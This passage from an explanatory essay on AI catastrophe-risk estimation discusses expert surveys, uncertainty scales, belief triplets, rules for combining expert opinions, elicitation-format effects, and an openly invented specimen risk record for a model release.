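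The 2025 study also covered safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do the laboratory work needed for an attack. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, but nobody has measured these effects either.

Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists in 2026, think risk modellers rely on expert judgement partly because most tests of AI compare AI models under controlled conditions. The modellers need to know what happens when real attackers use AI against defenders who respond. Nobody can check their figures against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. And since each risk model covers only a few scenarios, the total may be a lower bound on the risk, as it was for Carlsmith. A regulator could use such a figure to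 compare precautions, but not to declare a system safe.

### What shortens the distance

Researchers can shorten the chain between evidence and estimate by measuring one step at a time, as the laboratory trial did. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the forecasts at first ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The spread narrowed noticeably after respondents learned the trial's result and saw one another's predictions. But the median among those who answered both times fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because the trial had measured just one step. Respondents also thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the risk of an outbreak would roughly double.

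Researchers can usually improve an estimate most by measuring its least certain link. Suppose four links are each uncertain by a factor of three and the fifth by a factor of 30. The typical error of the product is then about 57-fold. Measuring one of the better-known links exactly would reduce it only to 49-fold, whereas narrowing the fifth to a factor of three would reduce it to 12-fold. In biology, researchers have mostly done the reverse, measuring what AI models know and relying on judgement for the number of attempted attacks. They have good reason to, because testing a model is much easier than studying people who might become attackers.

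Evidence from later steps in the chain can also help. A company's records of how people try to misuse its models are direct evidence of the number of attempts, and reports of failed attacks show where attackers get stuck. Such evidence goes out of date, so Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of each risk model's assumptions and the evidence for them. Researchers would then revise the affected links when a more capable AI model or a new kind of attack appears, without waiting for a scheduled review. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 is an obvious candidate to repeat.

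Measurement alone may not settle a decision. If the developer in the release example measured four of the five links exactly, the factor-of-three uncertainty in the fifth would still leave a range from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 3,300, which includes the break-even probability of 1 in 25,000.

Some decisions require estimates of fewer links. Suppose two safeguards cost the same, and one halves attackers' chance of success while the other cuts it by a third. The first is better whatever the number of attackers or the death toll, because those links affect both options equally. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that risk models may give the same ranking of precautions even when their estimates of the total damage differ widely. The developer still needs to estimate the whole chain to decide whether to buy the safety programme at all, because that decision requires weighing the $200 million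 price against the deaths the programme might prevent.

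## What to show beside an estimate

Suppose the developer in the release example estimates the probability of every link in its chain but publishes only their product, 1 in 10,000. A regulator who reads that figure can't tell how much evidence supports it.

Two engineers might each say that a valve has a 1% chance of sticking when used. The first has tested valves of the same design 10,000 times, and they stuck 100 times. The second has a new, untested design. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that would make the valve stick one time in ten, and that without the flaw it will never stick.

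For a bet on a single use, the two estimates are equivalent. But if the valve sticks the first time, the first engineer's estimate rises only to 1.01%, while the second's rises to 10%. The chance of sticking twice in two uses is 1 in 10,000 for the first valve and 1 in 1,000 for the second. A hundred trial runs would almost settle whether the new design has the flaw, but the first engineer would learn very little from them. Anyone who will face a risk repeatedly, or could study it before deciding, needs to know whether a 1% estimate reflects a well-known failure rate or uncertainty about what the rate is.

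### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 1% or less. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The panel generally states a likelihood only when it has enough confidence to support one, and it reports low-confidence findings mainly on matters of major concern.

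A 2015 standard for American intelligence analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), forbids them to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one source." A reader of "we have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" might think the analyst expected an attack.

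Neither likelihood scale has enough detail for rare catastrophes. The developer's whole plausible range, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, is "exceptionally unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. The lowest band in ICD 203 runs from 1% to 5%, so an analyst has no term for 1 in 10,000. Words also lose information about more ordinary events. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave numerical probabilities for political events. Rounding such forecasts to a few verbal categories makes them less accurate. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers interpreted the climate panel's phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this misreading.

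### What makes an estimate well supported

"Low confidence" can mean several things. In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed reporting three of them separately:

- how reliable the available evidence is
- how widely reasonable people's estimates differ
- how much the estimate is likely to change as new information arrives.

An estimate based on good evidence may still change greatly within days. On the eve of a close election, pollsters may have good evidence and agree on a 60% chance that one candidate will win, but everyone knows the figure will soon be 0% or 100%, so a decision that can wait should wait. For an AI catastrophe, the evidence is poor and the estimates differ widely, but the forecasters in the 2023 follow-up study knew of no evidence due by 2030 that was likely to narrow the gap much. Low confidence is a good reason to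 wait only when waiting is likely to bring useful evidence.

The risk scientist Terje Aven recommends stating the "strength of knowledge" behind a probability. Roughly, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts agree and the processes are well understood. It is weak if any of these conditions clearly fails. The developer's knowledge is weak because it has few relevant data and its advisers disagree. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that calling knowledge weak doesn't criticize the assessment. A study of a poorly understood danger can be done more carefully than a study of a familiar one.

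Wilson and colleagues examined how researchers report bias in AI hiring tools. Of 28 sets of results, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary. They then reanalysed a test in which an AI model chose the best 50 candidates from equally qualified Black and white men. The choices were discriminatory in 55% of cases by one common standard and 21% by another. The sampling error in each figure was less than two percentage points, so the choice of standard mattered far more. Someone who published only "55%, plus or minus 1.3" would have hidden the main source of uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues propose an "AI Risk Report Card" for such information, but have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

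How much detail to report depends on the decision. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels of uncertainty analysis in 1996:

| Level | What the analyst reports | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a danger exists | The model could cause a deadly accident |
| 1 | The worst case | A million deaths |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit | A probability of 1 in 100 |
| 3 | A best estimate | A probability of 1 in 10,000 |
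| 4 | One curve giving the chance of each size of loss, with the uncertainty averaged in | A 1 in 920 chance of a million deaths |
| 5 | Several curves, showing how uncertain the chances are | A 25% chance that the probability lies in each tenfold step of the range |

A regulator who wants to guard against the worst plausible case can stop at level 2. Calculating an expected loss requires level 4, which gives the mean. Deciding whether to pay for a study requires level 5, which shows how far the study's results could move the estimate.

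### Certainty, counter-certainty and ignorance

Lohn proposes expressing confidence in numbers too. An expert divides 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), and writes the result as a triplet, [C, N, I]. For the half-seen die, with one star and two blanks showing, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability by leaving ignorance out:

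p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3. Very different triplets can give the same probability:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and regards the outcome as random, like drawing a spade from a full pack of cards. An expert who gives the second has almost no evidence, and what little there is points three to one against catastrophe. Further research would be useless in the first case but could move the estimate almost anywhere in the second. A decision-maker who guarded against the worst case by using Plausibility as the upper limit would plan for a 25% risk in the first case and for near-certain catastrophe in the second.

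Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers might show what a disagreement is about. The sceptics and the worried forecasters whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250 could, mathematically, have had the same Belief. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried group's 25%. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is. Judging by the two groups' arguments, Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably differed, but nobody asked them these two questions.

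As with the die, the formula for p assumes that the hidden part of the evidence resembles the visible part, even when almost all the evidence is hidden. An expert with a triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] has hardly any evidence of catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead would give 49.9% for the second triplet in the table and still give 25% for the first. Printing the triplet is safer than printing a probability calculated from it.

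### When experts conflict

Triplets are harder to use when experts disagree. Lohn takes two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe (0.15 × 0.2) and 0.68 for agreement on safety (0.85 × 0.8). The remaining 0.29 is conflict.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. If the experts who gave 15% and 20% had meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, either rule would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The analyst's choices can therefore matter more than the experts' opinions.

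The results are stranger when the experts are further apart. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 0.1% and another 25%, the medians of the two groups in the follow-up study, and neither admits any ignorance:

| Method | Combined result |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.03% |
| Yager's rule | Belief of 0.03%, Plausibility of 25% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.8% |

Under Dempster's rule, adding the worried expert's opinion lowers the sceptic's estimate by two-thirds. This is because both experts think catastrophe is less likely than not, and the rule treats their opinions as independent evidence against it. People who study AI risk mostly read the same research, so their opinions aren't independent. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average.

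Lohn admits that these methods can produce "strange and varied outcomes", and that experts have had less practice giving triplets than probabilities. Triplets are useful for recording what each expert thinks, but a decision-maker can't tell from them which expert to believe. A report should show each expert's triplet before any combined figure.

### Percentages and odds

An estimate can also depend on how somebody asked for it. As well as running the XPT, its organisers surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. In a follow-up survey, they gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then asked for a value of X such that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. The median answers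 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1-in-X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. When the graduates answered in percentages, they seemed to agree roughly with the experts, whose medians were 6% and 3%. The second set of answers suggests that many of the graduates had no settled estimate.

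The organisers changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. An earlier study, *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), found that people gave very different estimates of rare hazards on a "1 in x" scale and an "x in 100,000" scale. Showing them other risks for comparison reduced gross overestimates of rare events but didn't remove the difference between scales. The new format and the examples may therefore both have lowered the answers about extinction.

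The choice of answer scale affects professionals' estimates too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked 409 members of an American association for psychiatry and law how likely patients were to harm someone. The clinicians whose answer scale had more options for small probabilities gave lower estimates, even after being taught how to make such judgements.

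An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the XPT's forecasters less than the public. Many of the experts already had views on these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only ten, their estimate would fall below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

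Research offers little help with such small probabilities. Ezra Karger, one of the XPT's organisers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most evidence about forecasting methods comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggested letting forecasters practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Afterwards, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its next research topics.

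A visual scale may help people estimate probabilities. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared open-ended questions with a line from 0% to 100% and a magnifiable version of it. Both lines reduced answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. But the questions were about health, and fewer round answers don't necessarily mean more accurate estimates of a catastrophe's probability.

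Until there is a better method, a developer could ask its advisers the same question twice, once for a percentage and once for odds of "1 in X". If an adviser answers 1% to the first and 1 in 50,000 to the second, neither figure deserves much weight.

### A specimen record

The record below applies these ideas to the release example. The advisers and individual steps are invented. All probabilities are in cases per million because readers find "1 in x" figures hard to compare. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a 1 in 700 chance is higher than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number.

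| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An accident caused by the new model kills at least one million people while the model is in use |
| Best guess | 100 in a million (1 in 10,000) |
| Mean | About 1,090 in a million, if each tenfold step of the range is equally likely |
| Plausible range | 1 to 10,000 in a million |
| Base rate and reference class | No such accident in 500 earlier releases of AI models, which gives about 2,000 in a million by Laplace's rule |
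| Reason for a lower estimate | Several safeguards would have to fail together |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak: few relevant data, and the advisers disagree |
| Who estimated, and how | Eight advisers, four of them employees, judged each step separately as a percentage. The developer multiplied the median answers, then asked for an overall figure per million as a check |
| Break-even probability | 40 in a million, for a $200 million programme that halves the risk |
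| What would raise the estimate | A serious near miss, or outside testers defeating the safeguards easily |
| What would lower the estimate | Outside testers trying hard to defeat the safeguards and rarely succeeding |

A second table gives the steps behind the best guess. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an ability that could kill people on this scale | 20% | Laboratory tests of the model |
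| Its safeguards fail | 10% | The developer's own attempts to defeat them |
| The failure happens where it could do enormous harm | 20% | Records of how customers used earlier models |
| Nobody stops it in time | 25% | A few emergency exercises, and judgement |
| At least a million people die | 10% | Judgement only |

The entry for the outcome matters because its definition can change the probability a lot, as the hiring study shows. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the XPT's organisers spent about six months on detailed definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction.

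Readers need to know who made the estimate because people's general outlook can affect their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. The developer's employees also have a reason to prefer a low figure, since a high one could delay the release.

The break-even probability shows whether a change in the estimate would change the decision. Suppose outside testers find that the safeguards fail 1% of the time, not 10%. If the rest of the estimate stays the same, the best guess falls to 10 in a million, which is below the break-even figure. But the mean falls only to about 109 in a million, so the programme is still worth buying. The decision would reverse only if the safeguards failed less than about 0.4% of the time. If the developer publishes that threshold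 before the tests, it can't easily reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

### Too much information

Such a record is a lot for a busy official to read. Karger and colleagues noted in 2022 that policymakers "aren't eager to sift through reams of metrics", but also thought that numbers without explanations persuade few people.

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments with weather forecasts in which people made better decisions, and trusted the forecast more, when they received well-calibrated probabilities. Wording also mattered in one series of experiments, where people made far more errors when told the chance that the wind would stay below 20 knots than when told the mathematically equivalent chance that it would exceed 20 knots. A safety record should therefore give the probability of an accident rather than the probability of avoiding it.

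Weather forecasters earn trust because they can check their probabilities against the weather every day. Nobody can check the developer's 100 in a million this way, so readers might trust it too much if it appeared alone. Adding a range doesn't seem to make readers reject a figure. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues published in 2020, readers recognised that a number with a range was less certain, but trusted it only slightly less. Describing the uncertainty in words reduced trust more.

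People can also distinguish between kinds of confidence. When Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their three dimensions on national security professionals, each dimension had a different effect on how the professionals judged a proposed action. These experiments used short statements rather than records with a dozen entries, so the developer could put the essentials in two sentences: "Our best guess is 100 in a million, but anything from 1 to 10,000 is plausible. The programme is worth buying if the average probability is above 40." Anyone who wanted to challenge the figures could read the full record.

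The format of even a short risk statement can influence a decision. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that clinicians in a study by Slovic and colleagues were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". Someone could therefore make a risk seem more or less alarming by choosing the format, without changing the number. Printing the figure in both formats makes this harder.

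### Excuses for dismissal

A more political objection is that opponents of a precaution will quote the words "weak knowledge" and ignore everything else. They may well, but weak knowledge undermines low estimates as much as high ones. Critics of the programme could dismiss "1 in 10,000" on its own as a guess, but if they have the record, they can be asked which entry is wrong and why the average probability should be below 40 in a million.

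There is some evidence that numerical estimates don't make officials complacent. Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner found that national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering more information, than those who received them in words. But the experiments were about decisions such as whether to carry out a military operation, where the risky choice was to act. People disagree about whether the risky choice is to release an AI model or to hold it back, so the result may not apply to AI.

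Reports of ignorance can also be used to exaggerate a danger. Lohn expects high ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers", which could lead governments to act more aggressively. But Plausibility is high for any danger that people know little about, including an invented one. A Plausibility of 99.7% would alarm most readers if it appeared alone, but they would be less likely to misread it beside a Belief of 0.1%.
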